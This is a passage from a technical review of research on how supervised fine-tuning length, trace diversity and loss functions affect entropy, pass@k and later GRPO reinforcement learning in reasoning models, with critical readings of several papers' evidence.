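Entropy is highest in the undertrained model, pass@K after 2 epochs, and pass@1 after 32. Between the first two checkpoints, the model lost a third of its entropy but solved more problems within K attempts, so much of the lost uncertainty was probably not useful. The later fall in pass@K is less certain than the earlier rise, because it amounts to about 17 of the 500 problems and Liu and colleagues report no repeated runs.

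They applied the same reinforcement learning, using GRPO, to the two checkpoints with more SFT. The overall score gives equal weight to two sets of benchmarks, five on mathematics and three on science and general knowledge. It rose from 9.1% to 17.0% for the checkpoint with 2 epochs of SFT, but only from 10.0% to 14.9% for the overtrained checkpoint, which had 32. Their tables don't include a score after reinforcement learning for the undertrained checkpoint, so we can't tell whether its higher entropy would have helped.

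During reinforcement learning, the overtrained model had much larger gradients than the other model, but its weights moved less and its reward improved less. Liu and colleagues call this a loss of plasticity, meaning that rewards can no longer change the model effectively. They also think that overtraining leaves the weights in a region where small changes have large effects.

The optimizer may explain how gradients can be large while the weights move little. Liu and colleagues used AdamW, which divides each gradient by its recent typical size, so a larger gradient does not by itself produce a larger step. The weights move far only if successive gradients point in similar directions. In the overtrained model, the gradients may often have pointed in different directions and partly canceled out.

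The large gradients are also evidence against the simpler explanation that an overtrained model samples nearly identical attempts, leaving GRPO nothing to learn from. In that case, most groups would have had uniform rewards, and the gradients should have been smaller than usual.

In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to handle simulated customer requests in τ-bench, using SFT examples and reinforcement learning tasks from an online shop. After reinforcement learning, the overtrained model completed 70.3% of the shop's test tasks, compared with 78.3% for the moderately trained one. But the overtrained model did better on airline tasks, which neither model had trained on, completing 19.9% compared with 16.1%.

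### Repairing an overtrained model

Liu and colleagues also tried to repair the overtrained checkpoint before reinforcement learning. First, they averaged its weights with those of the base model, which halves every change SFT made, including the few extreme ones.

They then looked for the neurons most responsible for the model's overconfidence. They ran the base model and the overtrained model on the same sample solutions and found the tokens where the two differed most in entropy. For each of these tokens, they estimated how much each neuron contributed to the token's logit and reset the top 1% of neurons to their values in the base model. The selected tokens were mainly logical connectives, the kind of word that Wang, Yu and colleagues found at forking points. The procedure took three minutes on one GPU.

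| Starting model | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| 2 epochs of SFT | 9.1% | 17.0% |
| 32 epochs | 10.0% | 14.9% |
| 32 epochs, averaged with base | not given | 17.0% |
| 32 epochs, averaged and reset | 5.4% | 17.5% |

Averaging alone brought the overtrained model level with the moderately trained one. The evidence for the neuron reset is weaker. Resetting 1% of neurons per token added half a point, but resetting 0.5% or 4% gave lower scores than averaging alone. Liu and colleagues compared these settings on the same benchmarks they used for the final results, which favors whichever setting happened to do best.

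The fully repaired model gained 12.1 points during reinforcement learning, more than any other, but the repair had first lowered its score by 4.6 points. The gain is therefore a poor measure of how trainable a checkpoint is. A team that wants the best final model should compare scores after reinforcement learning.

Dang and colleagues had already tried a similar fix, but they averaged a late SFT checkpoint with one from the end of the first epoch instead of with the base model. The averaged model had a higher pass@1 than the late checkpoint and a higher pass@k than the early one. Sampling the late checkpoint at a higher temperature also raised its pass@k, but never to the averaged model's level, and it lowered pass@1. After further training with GRPO, the averaged model reached a higher pass@1 with less data than either the last checkpoint or an early one.

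They also offer a reason to restore variety before reinforcement learning instead of during it. They analyzed a policy that makes a single choice among several equally good options and one bad one. Without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, both GRPO and the simpler REINFORCE algorithm eventually settle on one good option, because whichever one the policy happens to sample more often gets reinforced more. With the penalty, REINFORCE keeps the good options in their original proportions. The policy doesn't become more varied among good options than it was at the start in either case. This analysis is simplified, since real models make thousands of linked choices per response.

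### Two code models with one to six epochs

Few developers would train for 32 epochs. In *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, Aphale and Liu studied a more realistic range of 1.0 to 5.8 epochs. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-3B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B on 5,000 programming problems with traces written by Gemini 2.5 Flash. They then trained each selected checkpoint with 400 steps of GRPO, using groups of eight responses and DAPO's higher clipping limit, and repeated the experiment with three random seeds.

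During reinforcement learning, they tested each model every 50 steps on 40 HumanEval+ problems, with 20 attempts per problem. The table shows three-seed averages, with the highest pass@10 reached during training in the last column:

| Model | SFT epochs | Entropy | pass@1 before RL | Peak pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 1.0 | 0.227 | 15.1% | 80.6% |
| Qwen | 1.9 | 0.163 | 16.3% | 75.0% |
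| Qwen | 2.9 | 0.156 | 15.9% | 67.1% |
| Qwen | 3.8 | 0.171 | 17.3% | 60.8% |
| Qwen | 5.8 | 0.120 | 18.7% | 48.1% |
| DeepSeek | 1.0 | 0.399 | 35.1% | 86.1% |
| DeepSeek | 1.9 | 0.274 | 38.3% | 89.1% |
| DeepSeek | 3.8 | 0.285 | 41.3% | 88.1% |
| DeepSeek | 5.8 | 0.185 | 41.3% | 88.8% |

In every seed, the Qwen checkpoint with the highest pass@1 had the lowest peak after GRPO. For DeepSeek, the length of SFT made little difference, and four more epochs of SFT without reinforcement learning did not lower its entropy further.

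Aphale and Liu attribute Qwen's decline to a self-reinforcing cycle. Long SFT lowers entropy, so the rollouts in a group become nearly identical and receive the same reward. This gives GRPO little training signal, and the model deteriorates further. They use this account to derive two ways to identify a bad starting model.

The first is an entropy screen, which rejects a checkpoint if its entropy before reinforcement learning is below 0.18 nats. The screen measures entropy only at the start of the response, by running the model on the prompt without generating any text. This takes very little compute, but it omits nearly all of the positions that policy entropy averages over.

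The second is a threshold for the success rate, $p^*(g)$, below which more than half of the groups of $g$ rollouts have uniform rewards. It solves

$$(1-p)^g + p^g = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The threshold is a success rate of 15.9% for groups of four, 8.3% for groups of eight, and 4.2% for groups of 16. The share of mixed groups and the expected reward variance both change smoothly with the success rate, including at these thresholds.

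### Testing the entropy explanation

All five Qwen checkpoints began reinforcement learning with success rates between 1.8 and 2.3 times the threshold, and the most heavily trained one was the furthest above it. In one seed, that checkpoint's pass@1 fell from 18.7% before reinforcement learning to 8.5% at step 50 and 2.0% at step 200. It fell below the threshold only during reinforcement learning, so the threshold could not have identified it in advance. Aphale and Liu nevertheless write in the conference abstract that the threshold correctly classified both models before any reinforcement learning.

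The timing is also a problem for the proposed cycle. At a success rate of 18.7%, only about 19% of groups are uniform, so GRPO had plenty of mixed groups to learn from when accuracy began to fall. A lack of signal could explain why the model failed to recover, but not why its success rate more than halved in the first 50 steps. The model's pass@10 also rose from 17.6% at step 200 to 33.1% at step 400, so it was not completely stuck after the drop.

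Aphale and Liu estimate that 85% of groups were uniform at step 200. They calculated this from pass@1 on the 40 test problems instead of counting groups during training. The training problems came from another dataset and were filtered to those that a mid-length SFT checkpoint solved in 1 to 14 of 16 attempts, so the true share of uniform groups could have been quite different.

Screening checkpoints by entropy has worked slightly better. Across the 15 Qwen runs, entropy before reinforcement learning had a rank correlation of +0.69 with peak pass@10, and pass@1 had a correlation of −0.75. Pass@1 was therefore at least as informative as entropy, if one chose the checkpoint with the lowest pass@1. Aphale and Liu conclude in their conference slides that entropy is a better guide than pass@k, but 15 runs at only five SFT lengths are too few to show which of two such close correlations is stronger.

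Both correlations could reflect the length of SFT. As SFT continued, pass@1 generally rose, entropy generally fell and the final result got worse, so anything that changed steadily with training would have predicted the outcome. The checkpoint at 3.8 epochs offers a partial test because its average entropy was higher than at 1.9 or 2.9 epochs. If entropy determined the result, this checkpoint should have done better than both, but its peak was 14 points below that of the 1.9-epoch checkpoint and 6 below that of the 2.9-epoch checkpoint, as the length of SFT would predict.

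The DeepSeek results don't support the screen either. Aphale and Liu expect their exact cutoff to vary between models but say that lower entropy should still predict worse results. For DeepSeek, the checkpoint with the highest entropy had the lowest peak. The 5.8-epoch checkpoint did as well as the others. Its average entropy of 0.185 nats passed the screen, but the published spread implies that at least one of its three seeds was below 0.18.

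Another weakness is the small test set. It has 40 problems, so each is worth 2.5 percentage points, and repeating the training with new seeds does not make the problems more representative. But the 32.5-point difference between Qwen's best and worst peaks corresponds to 13 problems, which is hard to dismiss as noise.

However, Aphale and Liu found a much smaller difference in a second evaluation, which tested the models before and after reinforcement learning with 128 attempts per problem. Qwen's pass@10 after reinforcement learning ranged from 55.3% to 64.3%, a difference of fewer than four problems. At every SFT length, it was lower than before reinforcement learning. The 5.8-epoch checkpoint was still the worst, but its score of 55.3% was higher than its supposed peak of 48.1% during training. The number of attempts does not bias the pass@10 estimate, so the discrepancy is hard to explain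 if both evaluations used the same 40 problems, as they seem to have.

Aphale and Liu recommend the checkpoint trained with 1.9 epochs of SFT, which performed best in this second evaluation. But its entropy was 0.163 nats, so it would have failed their own screening test.

They also propose stopping a reinforcement learning run at step 150 if its entropy has fallen by more than half since step 10. In the seed they used to set this rule, it flagged the checkpoints at 2.9 and 5.8 epochs but missed the one at 3.8, which had the second-lowest peak. Stopping at step 150 would save 62.5% of the computation of a 400-step run.

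Two attempts to fix the 5.8-epoch checkpoint failed. A small penalty for moving away from the SFT model lowered its peak pass@10 from 52.7% to 46.1%. The second attempt used label smoothing, an SFT loss that moves a little of the target probability from the trace's token to the rest of the vocabulary. The model had the highest entropy in the study and a pass@1 of 60.0%, at which 98% of groups of eight would be mixed. It passed both the entropy screen and the threshold, but its peak pass@10 during reinforcement learning was 21.4%, the lowest of any model.

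Aphale and Liu reply that entropy is useful only when it reflects uncertainty among plausible tokens, and that label smoothing spreads probability over irrelevant tokens. That would explain why high entropy did not help, but not how a model that solved 60% of problems on a single attempt ended up solving so few within ten attempts.

Their data show that longer SFT, even within six epochs, can make a model perform much worse after reinforcement learning. The evidence that low entropy causes this is weak. They acknowledge that the case would be stronger if a method rescued collapsed checkpoints by preserving entropy.

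### When to stop

If too much SFT does harm, one remedy is to stop earlier. In *Getting Your LLMs Ready for Reinforcement Learning with Lightweight SFT*, Li, Huzhang and colleagues (2026) found, consistent with Kang and colleagues, that the SFT checkpoint with the best test score was often not the best starting point for reinforcement learning. They attribute this to "distributional forgetting", in which the model drifts too far from the base model before it starts to overfit in the usual sense.

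They recommend stopping supervised fine-tuning when the model's outputs are most varied. They measure variety with entropy and with self-BLEU, a score for how much wording the model's responses share (lower means more varied). In their mathematics experiments, reinforcement learning consistently gave better results when it started from the checkpoints with the most varied outputs than from those with the highest accuracy.

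This rule works only if variety first rises during SFT and then falls, as entropy did in the experiment by Fu, Chen and colleagues. If entropy falls from the start, following the rule means doing no SFT. For EvoLM-4B, it would have meant choosing the undertrained checkpoint over the one trained for 2 epochs, although the undertrained checkpoint's pass@K was seven points lower.

Skipping SFT can also lower final accuracy. When Fu, Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, its average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks was 49.4% with reinforcement learning alone, 47.3% with SFT alone, and 52.5% with SFT followed by reinforcement learning. But in a run with 350 steps of SFT, performance dropped temporarily when reinforcement learning began. The researchers also compared the models' token probabilities and found that reinforcement learning after SFT moved the model part of the way back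 toward the base model. They suggest that SFT may have moved it too far from the base model.

Pass@k could also be used to decide when to stop SFT. Dang and colleagues got better results when they started GRPO from the checkpoint with the highest pass@4 than from the last SFT checkpoint, even though more SFT would have raised pass@1 further. The average of an early and a late checkpoint did even better.

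## How the choice of examples changes entropy and pass@k

Two SFT datasets of the same size can produce models with different pass@k, even with the same loss function and training schedule. In most experiments, varied traces produced a higher pass@k than similar ones, and some of the advantage usually remained after reinforcement learning. The kind of variety that helped is harder to identify, because datasets with more varied solutions often cover different problems too. Only a few of these experiments also measured policy entropy.

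### Turning a trace into a fingerprint

Choosing varied traces from a pool of millions requires a way to compare them that takes little compute. For this selection, Zhang and colleagues use fixed rules that need no language model. The rules split each trace into steps at blank lines, sentence boundaries and linking words, then label each step by type. The researchers use ten types for most datasets, including computation, verification and backtracking, and 18 for the puzzle traces.

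The rules then count how often each type of step follows every other type. They also arrange the steps in a tree, where exploration opens a new branch and backtracking returns to an earlier point. Zhang and colleagues turn the counts and the shape of the tree into a list of numbers they call a fingerprint, which has 1,373 entries for a puzzle trace.

Suppose the steps in one solution are compute, check, compute, check, conclude, and the steps in another are compute, compute, compute, check, conclude. The first moves from computing to checking twice and back once, while the second moves to checking once and never goes back, so their fingerprints differ even if both reach the same answer. But an algebraic solution and a geometric one could both follow the steps compute, check, conclude, and they would then count as very similar under the rules. The fingerprint captures how a solution proceeds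 more than which mathematical idea it uses, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it can also reflect wording.

### Diverse and similar sets from one pool

To draw the diverse set from a pool of correct traces, Zhang and colleagues grouped nearby fingerprints into clusters and gave each cluster a share of the places in proportion to its size. Within a cluster, they started with the trace nearest the center and repeatedly added the one farthest from those already in the set:

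$$\text{next trace} = \arg\max_{i \notin S}\ \min_{j \in S}\ \lVert \phi_i - \phi_j \rVert$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the fingerprint of trace $i$ and $S$ is the set so far. The similar set consists of the traces nearest the average fingerprint. For example, if a single cluster had fingerprints at 1, 4, 5, 6 and 9 on a line and we could keep only three traces, the similar set would contain the traces at 4, 5 and 6, and the diverse set those at 1, 5 and 9.

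In the main experiment, they fine-tuned two copies of OLMo3-7B, an open 7-billion-parameter model, each on 50,000 traces of one sort. The traces covered 64 kinds of puzzle from RLVE, a collection of puzzle generators with automatic checkers. Both models then received the same 75 steps of GRPO on 384 kinds of puzzle. The 16.9-point lead in pass@8 is on the 321 kinds of puzzle in the test that appeared in reinforcement learning but not in SFT. The choice of SFT traces therefore affected performance on kinds of puzzle that the traces did not cover, even after both models had trained on those kinds in reinforcement learning.

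On the full test of 5,682 questions, the model trained on diverse traces solved 1,133 questions that the other model missed in eight attempts, while the other model solved only 53 that the first model missed. The published overlap implies that the model trained on diverse traces solved about 2,300 questions in total and the other about 1,220.

The advantage of diverse traces also extended to harder puzzles. The SFT traces came from difficulty levels 1 to 5, reinforcement learning went up to level 10, and the test went up to level 15. OLMo3-7B did better with diverse traces in every difficulty band. Qwen3-4B did too, in a run with 200,000 traces per set, but its lead was smaller, at 3.4 to 10.4 points of pass@k depending on the level.

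### What else differed between the two sets

The selection rule picks traces rather than problems, so the two sets can contain different problems. In one pair of 50,000-trace sets for Qwen3-4B, 10,482 problems had at least two solutions in the similar set, compared with 5,910 in the diverse set. If puzzles of one kind tend to produce similar traces, the similar set could also cover fewer kinds of puzzle. Part of the 16.9 points may therefore come from practice on more kinds of puzzle.

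An experiment on Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes onto targets, avoids that problem because every trace comes from the same game. After reinforcement learning, OLMo3-7B solved 53.6% of new boards within 64 attempts if it had been trained on diverse traces, and 31.4% if it had been trained on similar ones.

Diverse sets did better even when one teacher wrote every trace. To test whether mixing teachers explained their advantage, Zhang and colleagues had Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 write all the traces. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base on 10,000, 25,000 or 50,000 of them and followed each SFT run with GRPO. The diverse sets led at all three sizes, by 3.39 to 6.17 points of pass@8 averaged over ten mathematics competitions. The diverse and comparison sets had the same balance of broad subjects, but not necessarily the same problems.

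The similar set is deliberately narrow, and no team would choose it in practice, so random selection is a more realistic comparison. Zhang and colleagues compared their method with random selection and four other ways of selecting for variety on three public collections of traces. Their method had the best average score in every comparison, but the relative gains were only 1.2% to 10.8%. If another method scored 50%, for example, theirs would score between 50.6% and 55.4%.

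On the same collections, the lead over similar traces was 4.9 to 18.5 points of average accuracy in mathematics. However, Zhang and colleagues measured that lead after only 8 or 16 steps of reinforcement learning, while they made the comparison with random selection after the full 64. The larger figures are therefore weak evidence of how much of the advantage would remain after a long run. Every result also comes from one training run per set.

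Even a small gain may be worthwhile because the method takes little compute. Processing a pool of about 2.1 million traces took three hours on one machine without a GPU. Methods that run a language model over every trace needed between 64 and 232 GPU-hours on pools of about that size.

### Mixed groups before reinforcement learning

Zhang and colleagues suggest that varied traces help because they bring a correct solution within reach on more problems, which gives GRPO more mixed groups. To check this, they fine-tuned OLMo3-7B on 100,000 diverse or similar traces from another pool and sampled eight attempts at each of 64 mathematics problems before reinforcement learning:

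| Checkpoint | Problems with a mixed group | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before SFT | 33 | 51.6% |
| SFT on similar traces | 30 | 46.9% |
| SFT on diverse traces | 35 | 54.7% |

The model trained on diverse traces had more mixed groups despite a slightly lower average accuracy. Accuracy alone would have favored the other checkpoint.

But the two SFT checkpoints differ by only five problems out of 64, which could easily be chance, and the diverse checkpoint is just two problems ahead of the model before SFT. The OLMo3-7B pair from the main puzzle experiment adds a little evidence, because it also differed in the expected direction. Before reinforcement learning, the checkpoint trained on diverse traces had more mixed groups and fewer groups in which every attempt failed.

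Neither measurement shows that mixed groups caused the better final results. Zhang and colleagues propose testing this directly by filtering or reweighting the groups during reinforcement learning so that both models learn from the same number of mixed groups. If the lead disappeared, that would support their explanation.

They did not report policy entropy. The nearest equivalent is a comparison of wording among correct responses after reinforcement learning. For Qwen3-4B, the average distance between two responses, based on the word pairs they shared, was 17% greater over the first 128 words when SFT had used diverse traces, and 6% greater over the first 512 words. Some variety therefore remained after reinforcement learning, but it could be only in phrasing.

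### One teacher or twelve

Using several teachers is an easier way to get varied traces. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base on the same total number of traces from one, six or twelve open models, then trained it on Enigmata, a separate set of logic puzzles. With twelve teachers, its pass@64 on new Enigmata puzzles was about 18 points higher than with one. Expanding the SFT data from 16 kinds of puzzle to 399 added at most 6.4 points, and less than half a point with twelve teachers.

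After SFT on puzzles and reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, the twelve-teacher model also beat the one-teacher model on all four mathematics benchmarks, at both pass@1 and pass@64. The gains on the two measures could differ greatly. On MATH-500, with traces from 16 kinds of puzzle, pass@1 rose from 34% to 65%, but pass@64 rose only from 81% to 83%. Here the extra teachers mostly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally.

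These comparisons change both the number of teachers and which teachers write the traces. The single teacher was almost always DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. If its traces suited the student poorly, adding almost any other teacher would have helped. In a separate comparison, twelve teachers also beat Qwen3-14B alone. This makes it less likely that one bad teacher explains the results, but it does not isolate the effect of the number of teachers.

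Using more teachers did not always improve results. When Qwen3-1.7B received SFT on puzzles and reinforcement learning on other reasoning tasks, using two teachers gave an average pass@1 of 30.4% in mathematics, while using five gave 21.5%. Both beat one teacher on average. The combination of teachers seems to matter at least as much as the number.

### Three solutions to each problem

A fixed number of traces can cover many problems once or fewer problems several times. Ju, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Path Divergence*, compared training on 300 problems with one solution each to training on 100 problems with three different solutions each. They argue that training on one solution per problem teaches a model to settle on one way of solving it.

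Many solutions to the same problem may differ little in method. Ju and colleagues took 1,600 mathematics problems from the OpenThoughts3 dataset, each with at least ten complete solutions, and used a language model to compare the methods. For 58% of the problems, all the solutions followed essentially the same strategy.

To find solutions that do differ, they had a model summarize each one in three to five steps and converted each step into an embedding, a vector that represents its meaning. If solution $A$ has $m$ steps and solution $B$ has at least as many, the distance between them is

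$$D(A,B) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\min_j\big[1-\cos(a_i,b_j)\big]$$

where $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the embeddings of their steps. Each step of the shorter solution is compared with its closest match in the longer one, so a solution that merely adds detail to another counts as close to it. When Ju and colleagues used this distance to choose the most different pair for each of 100 problems, a model acting as judge agreed that the strategies differed 53% of the time, compared with 27% for random pairs. The judge itself matched human labels in 78% of cases.

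They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base for 12 epochs on each set of 300 traces and then applied the same reinforcement learning. The table shows pass@16:

| Benchmark | 300 × 1, before RL | 100 × 3, before RL | 300 × 1, after RL | 100 × 3, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 30.8% | 35.8% | 32.5% | 36.7% |
| MATH-500, hardest level | 77.4% | 79.3% | 79.1% | 82.1% |
| OlympiadBench | 66.6% | 68.1% | 69.4% | 71.1% |

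The average lead barely changed during reinforcement learning, going from 2.8 points to 2.9, and the lead in pass@1 grew from about 1 point to 2.6. Here, unlike in Shen's experiment with geometry problems, a higher pass@16 before reinforcement learning went with a better result after it.

The cause is less certain than it appears from the table, because Ju and colleagues chose the problems as well as the solutions. They picked the 100 problems whose solutions differed most, but picked the 300 problems in the other set at random. They also tested the two choices separately, always training on 100 problems with three solutions each. On the hardest MATH-500 problems, pass@16 was 77.2% with random choices, 77.4% when only the solutions were chosen for variety, 78.4% when only the problems were, and 79.3% when both were.

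On that benchmark, three random solutions to each of 100 problems did no better than one solution to each of 300. Most of the gain seems to have required problems that can be solved in several ways. Such problems might also be better training material for other reasons, such as their subject or difficulty. The differences are also small for a test of 134 problems, where each problem counts for 0.75 points.

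With the total still at 300 traces, pass@16 was highest with three solutions per problem and slightly lower with four or five. Each extra solution leaves room for fewer problems, so the best balance probably depends on how varied the available solutions are.

### Traces the model finds unlikely

The methods above look for traces that differ from one another. Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning*, look instead for correct traces that the model would be unlikely to write itself. They measure this with perplexity:

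$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{t=1}^{K}\log \pi(s_t \mid s_{<t})\right)$$

where $s_t$ is the $t$-th of the trace's $K$ tokens. A perplexity of 1 means that the model predicts every token with certainty. At 2.5, the typical probability of a token is 40%.

Because SFT on less likely tokens initially raises entropy, a model trained on unlikely traces should learn new solutions and lose less variety. Extremely unlikely traces are hard to learn from, so Mu and colleagues aimed for a middle range. From nearly two million correct traces by DeepSeek-R1, they sampled 50,000 with perplexities centered on 2.5 for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 3.0 for a 7-billion-parameter one. Among traces with similar perplexity, they preferred longer ones.

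The full version of the method adds 50,000 incorrect traces. Mu and colleagues generate incorrect traces with a lightly fine-tuned copy of the model and keep the ones to which the original model assigns the highest probability. A second loss term, $-\log(1-\pi(s_t \mid s_{<t}))$, lowers the probability of the tokens in these traces, which makes other continuations more likely.

This term needs a very small weight. If the model gives a token in an incorrect trace a probability of 0.99, the term's effect on the competing tokens is multiplied by 99, which can overwhelm the rest of training. Mu and colleagues used a weight of 0.0001. Tripling that weight reduced the smaller model's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 35.4% to 26.7%.

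They compared both versions with SFT on 50,000 random traces and on the 50,000 traces with the lowest perplexity. Every model then went through the same reinforcement learning. The scores are averages over six mathematics benchmarks, with k equal to 64 on one and 128 on the others:

| Model and SFT data | pass@1 before RL | pass@k before RL | pass@1 after RL | pass@k after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
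| 1.5B, likely traces | 18.1% | 59.1% | 19.4% | 59.5% |
| 1.5B, random traces | 20.2% | 64.0% | 22.7% | 62.9% |
| 1.5B, unlikely traces | 26.2% | 69.0% | 28.4% | 68.2% |
| 1.5B, full method | 25.6% | 69.4% | 29.0% | 68.8% |
| 7B, likely traces | 30.4% | 69.8% | 33.5% | 66.4% |
| 7B, random traces | 35.7% | 76.6% | 37.8% | 75.8% |
| 7B, unlikely traces | 38.8% | 80.6% | 41.3% | 76.6% |
| 7B, full method | 37.0% | 79.1% | 41.3% | 74.5% |

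Before reinforcement learning, unlikely traces gave higher scores than random ones at both model sizes, and likely traces gave the lowest. The preference for long traces does not explain this, because long traces with low perplexity helped only slightly.

The smaller model kept its advantage in both measures after reinforcement learning. With the larger model, the lead in pass@1 remained at 3.5 points, but the lead in pass@k fell from 4.0 points to 0.8 for unlikely traces alone, and the full method finished 1.3 points behind random traces. That gap amounts to only two or three competition problems across all the benchmarks, so it is not good evidence that the full method did harm. These results do suggest that Mu and colleagues improved the larger model's final accuracy without a lasting increase in the range of problems it could solve.

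Early in reinforcement learning, the 7-billion-parameter model's policy entropy was higher after SFT on unlikely traces than after SFT on random or likely ones, and it was highest with the full method. The full method started with lower accuracy than SFT on unlikely traces alone, but both ended at 41.3%. Its extra entropy may have helped it catch up.

The results do not necessarily contradict the concern of Zhang, Xu and colleagues that SFT wastes effort on passages the student would hardly ever write. Perplexity is an average over a whole trace, so a trace can have moderately high perplexity without containing many steps that the student would never take. Mu and colleagues also excluded the most extreme traces.

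### How filtering removes hard problems

Developers commonly sample several solutions from a teacher and keep only the correct ones, a procedure called rejection sampling. This removes mistakes, but it also favors easy problems. With four attempts per problem, a problem the teacher solves 90% of the time contributes 3.6 solutions on average. A problem it solves 5% of the time contributes 0.2, and 81% of such problems drop out of the dataset.

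*DART-Math* (2024) corrects for this by spending more attempts on hard problems. One version keeps sampling until every problem has the same number of correct solutions, and another collects more solutions for harder problems. The number of attempts needed rises quickly with difficulty. A problem with a 5% success rate takes 80 attempts on average to yield four correct solutions, and some problems never yield enough.

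More varied sampling can find correct solutions to some problems that a model rarely solves with ordinary sampling. *From Noise to Diversity* (2026) injected random embeddings into Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct as it worked on 32,737 problems that it had solved at most once in four ordinary attempts. Given the same number of new attempts, the model solved 49.7% of these problems with the random embeddings and 23.8% with ordinary sampling. Fine-tuning the model on the larger collection of solutions gave an average score 1.66 points higher than fine-tuning it on the collection from ordinary sampling.

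Hints can help a teacher solve problems that it cannot solve alone. In *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces*, Mahdavi, Farhadi and colleagues (2026) gave a teacher 2,500 competition problems, more than half of which asked for proofs. The teacher solved 768 without help. A second model, which had a reference solution, checked each failed attempt, cut it back to the last useful step and inserted a hint, and the teacher continued from there. If the teacher remained stuck, the second model made the hints more explicit. The hints raised the number of solved problems to 2,130.

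They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Instruct on different sets of traces and tested it without further training. The last column gives the share of 45 proof problems on which at least one of 32 attempts scored 5 or more out of 7, which makes it a form of pass@32:

| SFT traces | Number | AIME accuracy | Average proof score | Proof problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All unaided attempts | 2,500 | 60.6% | 0.97 | 15.6% |
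| Correct unaided attempts | 768 | 59.9% | 1.04 | 13.3% |
| With repaired attempts | 2,009 | 64.4% | 1.15 | 24.4% |

Dropping all the failed attempts removed more than two-thirds of the problems but changed the scores little. Correct solutions to the hard problems helped more, raising the number of proof problems solved from six or seven to eleven. The sets differ in size, and the hints contain information from the reference solutions, so the improvement is not due to problem difficulty alone.

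The repaired traces also contain more points of uncertainty. Mahdavi and colleagues ran the teacher's base model over the traces and counted tokens with an entropy above 2 nats. They found 1.0 per thousand tokens in the ordinary traces and 9.9 in those with hints. The student seems to have learned a related behavior. At difficult points it wrote passages resembling the hints, and its entropy rose during and just after them. A student trained on ordinary traces did not show this pattern.

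Training on both correct and incorrect traces sometimes works better than training on the correct ones alone. *Hint Tuning* (2026) compared training on 1,000 traces of mixed correctness with training on only the 421 correct ones among them. The full set gave 50.0% on AIME 2025 and 53.3% on problems from the 2025 Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament, while the correct traces alone gave 43.3% and 33.3%. Filtering had mainly removed long attempts at hard problems, but it had also removed more than half of the data. Training on a random 421 of the 1,000 traces would have shown how much of the drop in scores came from having less data.

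Including hard problems does not by itself preserve entropy. *POPE* gave a model the beginning of a reference solution to a hard problem, sampled until the model completed the solution correctly, and used the results for SFT. Entropy collapsed, and the model then solved fewer hard problems during reinforcement learning than one trained with *POPE*'s own method, which gives the same kind of hint during reinforcement learning instead. This comparison does not show whether the SFT was worse than no SFT.

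### Safety and conversation data

Evidence from outside mathematics and puzzles is sparse, and most of it concerns safety. In *Beyond SFT*, Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025) trained reasoning models to handle harmful requests. They analysed token entropy and the models' reflective passages, and concluded that reinforcement learning suppressed unsafe exploration but preserved the depth of reflection. The effect of SFT on safety and reasoning depended on the data. One safety dataset largely preserved accuracy on AIME problems, while two others reduced reasoning scores much more.

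*ToolSafe* (2026) describes a model that judges whether an AI agent's next action is safe. SFT reduced the entropy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 0.74 to 0.61, and SFT followed by reinforcement learning performed worse than reinforcement learning alone. The paper suggests that the lost variety may be part of the reason. That is possible, but EvoLM-4B lost a larger share of its entropy in its first two epochs of SFT, and both its pass@1 and pass@k improved.

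*Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) used a light SFT stage based on 1,000 harmful prompts. It lowered the learning rate and the number of epochs to keep the model's responses varied, and reports that this was crucial for later reinforcement learning. This result concerns the amount of training, while the entropy figures in *ToolSafe* compare one model before and after SFT. Neither finding shows whether a varied set of safety examples would preserve more entropy than a uniform set of the same size.

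Measurements of entropy or pass@k are hard to find for ordinary chat data or data that teaches a model a particular character. Pass@k requires a clear definition of success, which conversations often lack. Instruction-following tests come closest, because a program can check whether a response obeys requirements such as a word limit. On one such test, IFBench, Zhang and colleagues found that models trained on diverse traces scored lower than models trained on similar traces, by 0.6 points for one of their public collections and 1.0 for another. These small differences provide no evidence that the gains in mathematics extend to following instructions.

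## How the loss function changes entropy and pass@k

Ordinary SFT keeps pushing the probability of each trace token toward 1, even where other tokens would work equally well. Researchers have proposed many losses that weaken or redirect this push. On the same traces, the choice of loss can double a model's entropy or change its pass@16 by more than ten points, and some of the difference can remain after reinforcement learning. But researchers disagree about which losses help.

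### Taking probability from the leading token

Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the trace contains the third. Cross-entropy changes their logits in proportion to −0.4, −0.3, +0.8 and −0.1. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) object to two features of this update in *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*. It lowers the logit of every other token, however plausible, so a trace that contains "I like coffee" makes "tea" less likely. It also doesn't stop until the trace's token reaches a probability of 1.

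The simplest form of their remedy lowers only the logit of the model's most likely token, and stops once the trace's token has become the most likely. Their practical method, GEM, softens both rules. It replaces the model's probabilities in the cross-entropy update with a sharpened copy, $q$:

$$q(v) = \frac{\pi(v)^{1/\beta}}{\sum_u \pi(u)^{1/\beta}}, \qquad \Delta z_v \propto \mathbf{1}[v=y] - q(v)$$

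Here $y$ is the trace's token and $\beta$ lies between 0 and 1. The loss is ordinary cross-entropy at $\beta = 1$ and approaches the simple form as $\beta$ nears 0. Suppose the trace's token has a probability of 0.9 and one other token has 0.1. Cross-entropy raises the first token's logit by an amount proportional to 0.1. With $\beta = 0.5$, $q$ is 0.988 for the trace's token and 0.012 for the other, so the increase is about an eighth as large.

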